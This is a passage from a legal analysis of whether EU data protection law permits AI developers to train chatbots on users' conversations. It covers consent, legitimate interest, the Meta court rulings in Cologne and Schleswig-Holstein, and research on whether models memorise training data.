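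The prohibition also covers information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU accepted that a partner's name is not inherently sensitive, but held that Article 9 covered the publication because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from the name. On that reasoning, a man who asks a chatbot to suggest an anniversary present for his husband has given the company special category data. A student who asks how to revise while fasting for Ramadan probably has too.

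The Lithuanian case concerned named people on the open internet, and a developer could object that nobody in a training pipeline draws such conclusions about anyone. The objection has some force, but the later Facebook judgment, *Meta Platforms*, weakens it. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies whether or not the company is trying to obtain sensitive information. It also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers all of the data if even one item is sensitive. On a literal reading, one cancer diagnosis could bring a large batch of conversations under Article 9.

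Explicit consent requires an express statement. The EDPB accepts a Yes/No screen if the text clearly states the consent, and also suggests a two-step process in which the person replies "I agree" and then confirms with a link or a code. But when a user signs up, she doesn't know that she will one day write about cancer, so if she gives general permission for "any sensitive data in my chats", she has little idea what she is giving away. The app could ask at the end of each conversation that touches on health, but people would soon tire of the question. Excluding such conversations from training is probably easier for everyone, though a filter that catches the word "cancer" may miss the conversation about the anniversary present.

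The sister's data is a harder problem, because the woman in Lyon cannot consent for her sister, however well the consent screen is designed. The developer needs another legal basis for ordinary details about other people, most likely legitimate interests. For the sister's diagnosis, it also needs an Article 9 exception, and none is easy to find, so a developer that takes this seriously has to leave the letter out of its training data.

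### Children

When a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent, Article 8 requires a parent's permission if the child is under 16. Member states may lower that age to as little as 13. France has chosen 15 and Portugal 13, so a chatbot provider may need a parent's permission for a 14-year-old in Lyon but not for one in Porto.

The EDPB expects companies to make reasonable efforts to check ages, in proportion to the risk. In low-risk cases, a year of birth or an email to a parent may be enough. For riskier processing, the company might ask the parent to make a bank transfer of one cent. A parent's consent remains valid after the child reaches the age limit, but the young person can then withdraw it, and the company must tell them they can.

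These checks can't become a register of users' identities. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) concern a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. They advise platforms to avoid age checks that unambiguously identify users, and not to store the resulting age permanently on the basis of that Act alone. A developer that asks teenagers for consent would have to prove parental permission while collecting as little information as possible about the family.

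Article 8 applies only when a developer relies on consent. A company that asks a 14-year-old in Lyon for consent must therefore involve a parent, but one that relies on legitimate interest need only give the child's interests particular weight in the balancing test. Developers can avoid the problem under either basis by not training on minors' chats.

### Data from the phone and from other services

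Sometimes the law requires consent even where the GDPR would allow processing without it. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company stores information on a person's device or reads information already there. The exceptions are narrow, and one covers what is strictly necessary for a service the person has explicitly requested. The CJEU held in *Planet49* that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data.

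This hardly affects messages that users type and send themselves, but it matters much more for agents. If someone asks an assistant to text her brother, reading her contacts to find his number is strictly necessary. Collecting the rest of her address book for training is not, so the company would need her consent. The same probably applies to lists of installed apps and to screenshots that the assistant takes for training rather than for the task.

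The Digital Markets Act adds a rule for gatekeepers, the very large platform companies the Commission has designated, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs consent to combine personal data from one of its main platform services with data from its other services, or to use that data across services it provides separately. It can't rely on legitimate interest or contract instead. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper must wait a year before asking again for the same purpose.

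Whether this covers training is disputed. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in urgent proceedings about Meta's plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, saw no breach because Meta was not linking the same person's data across services. That is a reasonable reading of "combine", but the separate ban on using data across services doesn't obviously require linking.

The Commission and the EDPB published draft joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR in October 2025. According to Baker Botts' *EDPB and European Commission Issue Joint Guidelines*, they are meant to settle when a gatekeeper must obtain consent and when it can rely on another legal basis. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists combining user data for AI training among the issues at stake. The consultation drew over 100 responses (European Commission, *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation*,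 2026), and the final version was due by the end of 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR*, 2026).

### Do people read the question?

One of those responses came from ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to regulation. It predicted a new wave of "consent popups" that would repeat the failure of cookie banners. The EDPB accepts that people who face many requests suffer from "click fatigue" and stop reading them. That is a problem for consent, which depends on people understanding what they agree to.

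Experiments with cookie banners suggest that screen design strongly affects whether people consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they derived from EU law. In a small experiment with 40 people, they found that removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study by Christine Utz and colleagues of more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, also found that nudges had a large effect. More people accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Utz and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree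 to third-party cookies if websites asked about each purpose and left everything switched off by default.

These results are the best reason for a rule about defaults. If moving a button changes the consent rate by more than 20 points, a high rate is weak evidence of what people want. In its 2026 guidelines on online platforms, the EDPB similarly asks platforms that recommend content to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards the one based on profiling. The comparison with cookies has limits, because people see a cookie banner on almost every website but use only a few chatbots, each of which would need to ask about training once. Some may also be more willing to help improve a tool they use every day than to help an advertiser they have never heard of.

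### Conversations that people agreed to share

Some projects have collected large datasets by asking people first. For *WildChat* (2024), Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website to users who first accepted a consent agreement. In about a year the team collected one million conversations in dozens of languages. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit whose researchers helped create the dataset, later used part of it to train its Tülu 3 models. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, went further in 2023. More than 13,500 people wrote and rated about 161,000 messages specifically to train a chatbot, so it was clear that they expected this use.

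*WildChat* is clearly better than a default-on switch, but it isn't a perfect model of consent under the GDPR. Users got free access in return for their conversations, and the EDPB says that consent must not be exchanged for a service. The defence is that the website existed to gather conversations and was open about it. The limits on withdrawing consent are harder to defend, because nobody can recall a public dataset once others have downloaded it.

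The consent also covered only the person typing, but people often paste in text that others wrote when they ask for translations or code edits. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of *WildChat* conversations by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, found personal details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. It also found that software for detecting names and numbers misses sensitive subjects such as sexual preferences and drug use.

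Volunteers aren't a random sample either. An automated check flagged about a tenth of the user messages in *WildChat* as toxic, perhaps because the website that collected them required no account and attracted people who didn't want to be identified. A developer that trained only on volunteers' chats would have to correct for this kind of skew, and it would have far too little text for pretraining. Fine-tuning needs much less text. InstructGPT's training used example replies to about 13,000 prompts. Developers now use much larger sets, but a chatbot with 100 million European users would still have 100,000 contributors if only 0.1% consented.

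## Can a developer rely on legitimate interest and an opt-out instead?

Most developers that serve the EU train on consumer chats by default, cite legitimate interest as their legal basis and let users opt out. The GDPR permits this in principle, since consent has no priority over the other legal bases.

A company that relies on legitimate interest must show, under Article 6(1)(f), that it pursues a legitimate interest, that it needs the personal data to do so, and that users' interests and rights do not override that interest. It should assess these points before training starts and keep a record. No regulator has to approve the assessment, so a developer may train for years before a regulator or court rejects its reasoning.

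### Does the developer have a legitimate interest?

Most developers can pass the first step easily. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB expects an interest to be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot can meet that standard.

A purely commercial interest can qualify too. The Dutch regulator fined the national tennis federation, KNLTB, €525,000 for selling its members' personal data to two sponsors, arguing that an interest is legitimate only if the law itself recognises it. In October 2024 the Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (C-621/22), holding that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it isn't contrary to the law. An AI developer can therefore cite selling a better product as its interest in training on chats.

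The rule against speculative interests matters more for old logs, because a company that keeps every conversation in case a later model can use it has no definite project to cite.

### Does it need the conversations?

The second step is harder. According to the EDPB, regulators should ask whether the processing would achieve its purpose and whether a less intrusive method would achieve it just as effectively. If a company can achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary. The amount of data also has to be proportionate. In the Facebook case that the EDPB cites, an advocate general wrote that it isn't enough for the data to be useful.

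Instead of training on everyone's chats, a developer could pay people to write prompts, generate artificial conversations, strip out names, take a small sample, or use only volunteers' chats. How well these alternatives work depends on the stage of training. Chats make up a small part of the text used in pretraining, so a developer would struggle to show that it needs them there. It has a better case for fine-tuning, where real questions are harder to replace.

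Relying on volunteers is the alternative that developers would find hardest to argue against, because even a tiny rate of consent could supply enough people for fine-tuning. A developer could reply that so low a rate would yield very few speakers of Estonian or Maltese. That is a fair reason to want more data in small languages, but it doesn't show that the company needs everyone's chats in English.

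Critics of the industry can also cite KNLTB. The CJEU observed that the federation could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted it to pass on their data. The EDPB refers to this passage when it discusses companies that have a direct relationship with the people concerned, although it notes that the case was about disclosure to third parties. A chatbot company can ask its users directly, whereas a company that scrapes websites usually has no way to reach the people whose data it collects.

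The EDPB doesn't take this reasoning to its limit, which would rule out legitimate interest for any company that could ask for consent. It leaves that basis open to such companies and takes technical safeguards into account when assessing whether the processing is necessary.

### Whose interests weigh more?

In the third step, the developer weighs its interest against its users' interests, including control over their own data. The EDPB tells regulators to consider the kind of data, the scale of the processing, the amount of data about each person, and whether children are involved. Processing financial or location data can seriously affect people, even though Article 9 doesn't cover it. Chat logs contain both kinds, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may leave thousands of messages in a year. Benefits also count, so the developer can argue that users get a better assistant.

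The EDPB also warns that large-scale, indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. The warning is about web scraping, but the concern may be stronger for chatbots. If the woman in Lyon thought a contractor might read her letter, she might leave out her sister's diagnosis and get a worse letter, or not ask at all.

The balancing depends largely on what users can reasonably expect when the company collects their data. Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, users' interests may prevail over the company's if they don't reasonably expect the further use. According to the EDPB, users are less likely to expect training if the company doesn't mention it, but mentioning it in a privacy policy doesn't prove that they expect it. The EDPB also says regulators should consider the relationship between the company and the user, the nature of the service, the privacy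 settings and whether the data was public.

For models already in use, the EDPB distinguishes between using data to adapt the service to one user and using it to change the service for everyone. Most people who tell a chatbot that they are vegetarian would expect it to stop suggesting meat dishes. They have less reason to expect their messages to change the answers other people get.

If users' interests seem to prevail, the company can add measures to reduce the impact. The EDPB suggests several that suit chat logs:

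- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones;
- leaving a reasonable period between collecting the data and training on it, so that people have time to exercise their rights;
- offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins;
- deleting data on request even where the law doesn't require it;
- letting people report that a model has repeated their data.

In the balancing test for legitimate interest, a company's safeguards count in its favour only if they go beyond what the law already requires. Deleting chats it doesn't need, for example, doesn't count, because the data minimisation principle already requires it.

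CNIL takes a similar view. In its June 2025 recommendations on legitimate interest, it accepts that offering a chatbot or improving a product can be a legitimate interest, so a company may in principle reuse its users' conversations without their consent. It expects safeguards such as clear notice and a chance to object in advance. CNIL has also published instructions for opting out of training at the main chatbot companies. These are useful, but only people who already know about the training will look for them.

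### An opt-out and the right to object

The opt-out in a chatbot's settings is usually more generous than the right behind it. Under Article 21, a person can object to processing based on legitimate interest "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop, unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. In law, therefore, the company could ask the woman in Lyon for her reasons and refuse her. (The right is absolute only for direct marketing.)

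An opt-out that users can use without giving reasons goes beyond what Article 21 requires, so the EDPB counts it as a mitigating measure. Google's Keep activity setting is a weaker measure because users who opt out also lose their chat history.

Article 21(4) also requires a company to tell people explicitly about their right to object, no later than its first communication with them, and to present that right separately from other information. A link in the middle of a privacy policy doesn't meet this requirement. For a chatbot, a notice on the first screen with the opt-out switch beside it would meet it.

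### What the EU courts have said about improving products

In July 2023, the CJEU ruled on Facebook's collection of data about what its users did on other websites and apps (*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, C-252/21). Facebook linked this data to users' accounts and used it mainly for personalised advertising. Meta argued, among other things, that it had a legitimate interest in improving its product. The Court didn't rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest. But, as the EDPB notes in its opinion, the Court doubted that this interest could override users' interests and rights, given the scale of the processing, its impact on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. The Court had particular doubts where the user was a child.

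The judgment left Meta some room to argue legitimate interest, and Meta kept relying on it for advertising. In October 2023 the EDPB ordered a ban on that processing. Meta challenged the order and lost on 9 December 2026, according to the General Court of the European Union's press release *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026). The court held that Meta had not shown that less intrusive means would fail to serve its interests, and that users could not reasonably have expected such use of their data without their consent. Meta can still appeal to the CJEU on points of law.

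Neither case concerned AI training, and developers can point out that it differs from behavioural advertising. Behavioural advertising builds a profile of a person and then acts on that person, while training on the letter from Lyon changes a model slightly for everyone and isn't meant to produce any decision about its author. But the letter is more intimate than most of the clicks that Facebook recorded. The cases matter mainly because a chatbot company has to address the same points that decided them. In both, the company had an acceptable commercial interest but lost because of the scale of the processing, the users' expectations or the available alternatives.

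### The Cologne judgment

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne issued the ruling that most favours developers. In April, Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on content that adults in the EU had made public on Facebook and Instagram, and on their interactions with Meta's AI. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation for the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, sent a warning letter and then applied for an injunction on 12 May.

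The application covered only public content, such as posts, comments, profile pictures, photos, videos and Marketplace reviews. The consumer organisation did not challenge Meta's use of AI interactions, so the court did not decide whether Meta could train on them. The European judgment that developers have most reason to cite therefore doesn't cover chat logs.

On the first step, Meta described an assistant that would answer questions in real time, help plan holidays and draft texts, and adapt to regional customs. The court found this interest specific enough. It also found the interest current, because Meta wanted to start training within days.

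The consumer organisation argued that Meta had less intrusive options, such as using anonymised or artificial data or training only on people's interactions with its AI. It also wanted Meta to show that it needed every item of data. The court agreed that Meta had to prove necessity, but because the proceedings were urgent, Meta only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. The judges found no alternative that was reliable enough. They reasoned that, since the EDPB accepts legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, courts must not set conditions that nobody can meet. Scraping other websites would have been more intrusive and would not have supplied the regional material Meta wanted.

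The Hamburg data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta's German office, broadly agreed at the hearing that the training was necessary, but had doubts about especially intrusive details such as number plates and credit card numbers. Meta replied that it removed identifying details from the data, and the court accepted this.

In the balancing step, the judges considered only the effects of the training itself and left harms from later use of the models, such as disinformation, to future cases. They gave weight to the risk that a model might memorise personal data, the difficulty of removing data afterwards and the opacity of large models. But these posts were already public, and often appeared in search engines, so the judges didn't expect training to have many new social or professional consequences for people.

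Much of the court's remaining reasoning depended on the opt-out. Users could make their posts private or fill in an objection form, and Meta had told them by email and in its apps. The judges thought that about six weeks was enough time to decide and that an average user could easily complete the form. They conceded that ordinary users could hardly judge the technical background, but reasoned that anyone in doubt could object.

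The court was stricter about expectations. It held that users had to expect training only on content posted from 26 June 2024, when Meta had originally planned to start. It found no such expectation for older posts, because training went well beyond the general product improvements that users might anticipate. It also refused to infer expectations from what other AI companies did. The Hamburg commissioner considered that people have less reason to expect a model that Meta develops for anyone to use than AI that only improves an existing service.

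Meta still won on the older posts. The judges held that users who minded could object, and that Meta's interest was very weighty, partly because the EU's AI Act aims to give Europe a leading role in trustworthy AI. The reliance on objections is the least comfortable part of the reasoning, because the users with the least reason to expect training most needed to read an email in the spring of 2025 to learn that they could object.

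### Sensitive data in the Cologne case

The judges had no doubt that the training set would contain special category data, which the GDPR generally prohibits companies from using. They thought the exception for data that people have manifestly made public covered details users had posted about themselves on a public account. It didn't cover details users had posted about other people, because nobody can give up that protection on someone else's behalf.

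The court nevertheless allowed the training. In 2019 the CJEU had held that a search engine must comply with the ban on processing sensitive data only once an affected person asks it to remove a result. The Cologne judges applied this idea to AI training and concluded that Meta would have to act only if the person asked it to take the data out of the post or the training set. Their practical reason was that any large dataset contains sensitive data, so a literal reading of the ban would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU.

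That argument shows why the exception matters, but not that the law contains it. The judges acknowledged that the CJEU had already refused to exempt companies that process sensitive data without seeking it. They distinguished those rulings because the cases concerned personalised advertising and online orders for medicines.

### How much the ruling settles

The court could examine the case only briefly and could not refer questions to the CJEU. On sensitive data, it said that a court hearing the main case would have to consider a referral. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the interim ruling is final, although separate main proceedings remained possible. The consumer organisation later told Computer Weekly that it was still considering whether to pursue them. A data protection chief quoted in the same article thought that only the CJEU could settle the matter.

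Opinions on the ruling were divided. The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the dismissal convincing, and Taylor Wessing (2025) told clients that the court's reasons were important for any company wanting to train AI on user or customer data. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

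The most detailed criticism comes from Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*. She objects that the judgment never mentions Llama, the general-purpose model Meta was training, or how people would use it. Without this information, she argues, a court can't assess the risk that someone extracts personal data from the model. She also thinks the judges relied too heavily on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish DPC published the night before the hearing.

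Pesch also reports that, at the hearing, the judges had seemed inclined to rule against Meta under the Digital Markets Act. She relies on the accounts of two people who were there, one of them on the consumer organisation's side. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, so this matters less than her point about Llama, which readers can check against the published text.

SOMI, a Dutch foundation, applied to a second German court for an injunction on 27 June 2025, a month after Meta had begun training. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) dismissed the application on 12 August because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April and had waited too long, so the court did not need to decide whether the training was lawful.

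The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court still gave its view, which contradicted the Cologne court's. Meta had said that its model was extremely unlikely to output personal data about private individuals but hadn't ruled it out, so the court concluded that the model and its training data must contain such data. It thought that Article 9 prohibited processing sensitive data that users had posted about people who had no account and hadn't agreed, so Meta could not justify that processing by balancing interests. The Hamburg commissioner had made the same point at the hearing.

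The Schleswig judges also identified a weakness in the comparison with search engines. A person can search for her own name and ask for a result to be removed, but she can't find out whether her data is in a training set. A ban that applies only after she asks therefore gives her little protection. The judges' remarks aren't binding, but on this point they fit the CJEU's case law better than the Cologne ruling does.

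### Do private chats differ from public posts?

Meta's case in Cologne was stronger because the posts were public. That reduced the harm from training, brought users' own sensitive data within an exception, and gave people a second way to opt out, by making their posts private. None of this helps a chatbot company. The woman in Lyon showed her letter only to the chatbot, she didn't make her sister's diagnosis public, and she couldn't opt out by making her conversation private, because it already was.

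Chatbot companies have some better arguments than Meta had. Someone who types into a chatbot knows that she is using AI, and a notice about training is easier to understand there than on a social network she joined years ago to share photos. The new model may also be the next version of the product she uses. The consumer organisation in Cologne even suggested that Meta should train on AI interactions instead of public posts. But it was proposing an option it considered less intrusive, and had no reason to examine that option's problems.

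The industry responds that the law should not treat a company's own user data as off limits. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank that the law firm Hunton runs with funding from member companies, argued in a December 2024 paper on generative AI that developers should be able to rely on legitimate interest to train on both scraped data and data they already hold, provided they reduce the risks and people's rights don't outweigh the interest. It also argued that data minimisation need not mean small datasets, since a model may need a lot of data to work well.

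CIPL is right that the GDPR contains no rule against using first-party data. The EDPB also sees an advantage in a direct relationship with users, because the company can easily inform them. But the relationship also makes it easier to ask for consent, and people confide in a chatbot because the conversation is private. A developer that cites the relationship in its arguments about notice has to accept both of these points too.

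Private chats also contain text that the user didn't write. Pesch found in September 2025 that, according to Meta's objection page, the company doesn't train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. One member of a family group can therefore pass on everyone else's messages by asking the assistant to summarise them. If she hasn't opted out, the others have no obvious way to object, and they may not know that she used the assistant.

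### People who never saw the notice

People can't use an opt-out they don't know about. The Cologne judges assumed that an average user would read an email from Facebook and understand that she needed to act. A 2025 survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany suggests otherwise, though it comes from an interested party. The Gallup Institute conducted it for noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. noyb reported that many respondents did not remember seeing Meta's notice, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their data to train AI.

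noyb was campaigning against Meta's training and had threatened to sue, so it had an interest in the result. People also tend to refuse when a survey asks whether a company may use their data, and the answer costs them nothing. The legal test concerns what users can reasonably expect, which isn't the same as what they want. Someone may fully expect training and dislike it.

Even so, the gap between 7% and a default that includes everyone who stays silent is too wide for question wording to explain. If most users who dislike training never opt out, a low opt-out rate can't show that users accept it. Developers should therefore be wary of citing such rates in their assessments. They could ask a random sample of users whether they know that the company trains on their chats, and publish the results. If half didn't know, the company would have trouble claiming that its users expected the training.

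An opt-out can be hard to use even for people who know about it. When Meta first announced its plans in 2024, the option was so well hidden, according to Pesch, that media outlets published step-by-step guides to it. Cole (2026) reported in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that users were still sharing such guides in October 2026. The form asked people why they objected, and two users said that Meta had approved their requests. When Cole made her American account appear to be in London, she could see the option, but the form returned an error. The error may have occurred because her account is American, so her test doesn't show that the form fails for Europeans.

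Chatbot settings are generally simpler than this. Changing a switch in the privacy menu takes seconds, and a company can show a notice the next time the user opens the app. A developer could also wait to train on each new user's chats until she has seen the notice and had, say, 30 days to respond. That would follow the EDPB's suggestion of a gap between collection and training, and it would exclude the chats of people who sign up, ask one question and never return.

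An opt-out for account holders doesn't protect the people they write about. The sister in Lyon has the same right to object as the account holder, but to use it she would have to know that the letter exists, and the company would have to find her in it without an account number to search for. Meta's form has the same gap. Pesch points out that people who object can still end up in the training data through posts that other users share. Even with a good opt-out for account holders, the developer therefore has to protect third parties without waiting for them to object, by filtering out names, medical details and whole conversations that are mainly about someone else.

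### Why the balance needs a precise purpose

Every step of the assessment refers to what the developer is trying to do. The EDPB notes that defining the interest more precisely makes the benefits and risks on each side clearer. The table applies the three steps to three purposes that a chatbot company might state.

| Stated purpose | Interest | Necessity | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To improve our services" | Too vague to assess | Nobody can say which chats the company needs or whether other data would do | Users can't foresee the use, and the company can't show what they gain |
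| "To develop a large language model that can answer questions, write, summarise and translate text, and write computer code" | Clear enough | Almost any chat is useful, so a regulator can question little except the volume | Users may expect some training, but the model may serve products they never use |
| "To fine-tune our chat assistant to follow instructions, using conversations from the past 12 months" | Clear | A regulator can ask whether a sample, volunteers or artificial chats would work as well | The benefit goes to a service they use, and the time limit reduces the data about each person |

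The second wording would probably satisfy CNIL's test for a specified purpose, but it does little to help the developer explain why it needs any particular conversation. The developer's best evidence would be an experiment that trains one model with the chats and another without them, then compares the two on tasks that users care about. Developers constantly run comparisons like this for their own reasons, but they can run a useful one for a regulator only after deciding what the training is supposed to improve.

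A vague purpose also makes it harder for a company to refuse an objection. If a user objects under Article 21, the company must demonstrate compelling grounds to continue using that person's data. "We are improving our services" would not meet that standard. A company might meet it if it needed one user's conversations to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice about insulin, at least until it had built a test that didn't include them.

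## Does the limit still bind once the data has shaped a model?

Purpose limitation applies to personal data, so it restricts what a developer does with a trained model only if the model still contains personal data. If a user's conversation was used for training, the developer could delete every copy of it the next day, and the model would still keep whatever it had learned from it.

### What a conversation leaves behind

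By the end of a training run, the letter may exist in several places. The original is in the woman's chat history. A copy, perhaps without her account number, is in the training set, and another may be in an evaluation set. A contractor may have written an example reply that mentions her sister's illness. The developer also keeps checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training so that engineers can compare them or resume after a crash.

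An engineer can find a user's letter requesting leave by searching the text files for her employer's name, and then delete it. The model's weights contain no such entry, because each training example shifts billions of numbers by tiny amounts and later examples shift them again. Usually, all that remains of a letter like hers is a slightly higher chance that the model will word a request for leave well. Occasionally, a model learns a passage closely enough to repeat it.

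### How much can anyone get back out?

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights store the text in some form, and extraction happens when the model reproduces that text in its output. Researchers normally accept a near-verbatim match as evidence of memorisation only if it is at least 50 tokens (word fragments) long, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence.

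That standard suits books better than private facts. "My sister has cancer" is only four words long, so a model could reveal it without producing a match long enough to count as proof of memorisation. Longer matches can also mislead, so *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends running the same test on comparable text that the model never saw. In one such comparison, capable models reproduced unseen passages about as often as training passages, because they were copying text from the prompt.

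Commercial models do sometimes repeat long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested 14 books on four commercial models and extracted two whole books, *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper warns against drawing wider conclusions from so few books. Famous novels also probably appear many times in training data, whereas the letter from Lyon appears once or twice.

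Chatbots that take bookings are a closer comparison. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Llama 2 7B on 8,438 dialogues from a public research dataset. The bot condensed each customer's request into a short record, such as a restaurant, time and party size, and the researchers tried to recover those records. Without hints, up to 67% of the individual values they recovered came from the training data, but at most 26% of the complete records did. When they supplied part of a record, the best results rose to 100% for values and over 70% for records. Many of the correct answers were ordinary details, such as a train on Friday for two people, so a match rarely exposed a particular person.

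Zhang and colleagues reasoned that nobody could recover the customers' messages, because the bot only reads them and never learns to write them. An experiment by Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, makes that reasoning less reassuring. They studied a model trained on maths problems with reinforcement learning. The model receives the problems as input in this kind of training, yet it later repeated some of them word for word. The probability that it would generate certain problems had risen about a millionfold, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Chatbot developers use logged prompts as input in the same way.

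Barbero and colleagues also found that searching for matching strings undercounted copying from fine-tuning data by a factor of at least ten, because the model often changed small details. A changed digit makes a leaked phone number useless, but a loose paraphrase of the letter would still reveal the diagnosis. They tested only open models, and their data was mostly maths and instructions, with no private chats.

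The best evidence on the other side comes from *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. Given the text that preceded an email address in the training data, the largest model completed the address in about 1% of cases. Most of those successes came when the prompt already made the address easy to guess, for instance by containing the person's name. The models tended to reproduce phone numbers when the prompt contained a fax number that differed by a digit or two. Once Luo and colleagues excluded such cases, recovery fell to almost nothing.

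Later training can restore some of a model's recall of personal data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, trained six small models on names and email addresses from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, then on unrelated text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. Further fine-tuning on examples the models had generated themselves raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points. Email addresses are easy to guess from names, but guessing doesn't explain the whole gain, because the same fine-tuning produced no gain in a matching model that had never seen the addresses. The effect was much weaker for random pairings.

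None of these researchers had access to a commercial chatbot's logs, and earlier studies suggest that larger models memorise more. A model is unlikely to reproduce a single ordinary letter in full, but the risk is greater for someone who pastes the same CV into a chatbot every week, since repetition makes memorisation more likely.

### Is a trained model personal data?

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB did not treat all models alike. Some contain personal data by design, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. The developer of an ordinary chatbot may claim that its model is anonymous, but it has to show that there is only an insignificant risk of somebody extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtaining such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

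The EDPB applies the test for anonymity to "any data subject", so a model must pass it even for the user with the least protection. A developer that trained on a hundred million conversations can't call its model anonymous if there is a realistic way to retrieve one person's diagnosis from it.

What is realistic depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use, including their cost, the time they take and the available technology. An internal model that only employees can query may pass even if the same model would fail once its weights were published. Output filters reduce what people can extract through queries but do not stop someone who has the weights. Regulators can ask for test results, although the EDPB notes that resisting known attacks proves resistance only to those attacks. The findings of Li and colleagues suggest that a model that passed every test on release may leak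 more after a customer fine-tunes it.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) had taken the opposite view five months earlier, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). A model splits the name Mia Müller into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", then stores relationships between fragments, for example that "ller" often follows "Mü". HmbBfDI argues that such a relationship doesn't point to anyone, unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number, which the Court of Justice has treated as personal data. It accepts that attackers have made fine-tuned models reproduce training data, but doesn't consider the attacks reasonably likely, because they take too much work and may be illegal.

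Three conclusions follow from this view. Storing a model isn't processing personal data. People can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. Developers must train lawfully, but a breach in training doesn't make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The argument about fragments is weak because it would apply equally to any document on a computer, which is also stored as numbers that mean nothing individually. A name in a document is still a name if software can put it back together. The EDPB similarly says that encoded information can relate to a person even if the link isn't apparent. The argument about effort is stronger, and the findings of Luo and colleagues support it for contact details. But it shows only that many models may be anonymous, which the EDPB also accepts. HmbBfDI adds that an attacker would need the training data to confirm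 a leak, but the developer already has that data.

Germany's regulators disagree on this. In a press release opening a consultation on AI models, the federal commissioner's office, BfDI (2025), wrote that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Schleswig-Holstein court reached a similar conclusion about Meta's model.

If a model contains personal data, the purpose stated at collection still limits how the developer can use the model. The developer needs a legal basis to run it and can't give it to an advertiser or an insurer without checking that the new use is compatible with the original purpose. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR still covers the training that produced it and every new prompt, but not the model itself, so the developer may license it for any use that other laws allow. That freedom gives developers a good reason to reduce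 memorisation, which also protects their users.

### When the training was unlawful

A regulator that finds unlawful training can impose a fine, restrict the processing for a time or order the company to delete part of the dataset. If partial deletion isn't possible, the EDPB says, the regulator may order deletion of the whole dataset or of the model itself. The regulator must act proportionately, considering the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would remedy the breach.

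The EDPB then considers whether unlawful training also makes later use of the model unlawful, and distinguishes three scenarios:

1. The model contains personal data and the same company uses it. Regulators decide case by case how far the missing legal basis affects deployment. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the earlier breach counts against it in the balancing test.
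2. The model contains personal data and another company uses it. That company should have made appropriate checks, for example on where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. The riskier the use, the more thorough the checks must be.
3. The developer made the model anonymous before anyone deployed it. The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the unlawful training doesn't affect later use. A regulator can still act against the training, and the company must prove the anonymity it claims.

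In the third scenario, a company may be able to keep the benefit of unlawful training unless a regulator orders it to delete the model. In HmbBfDI's view, every language model falls into that scenario. National law can be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

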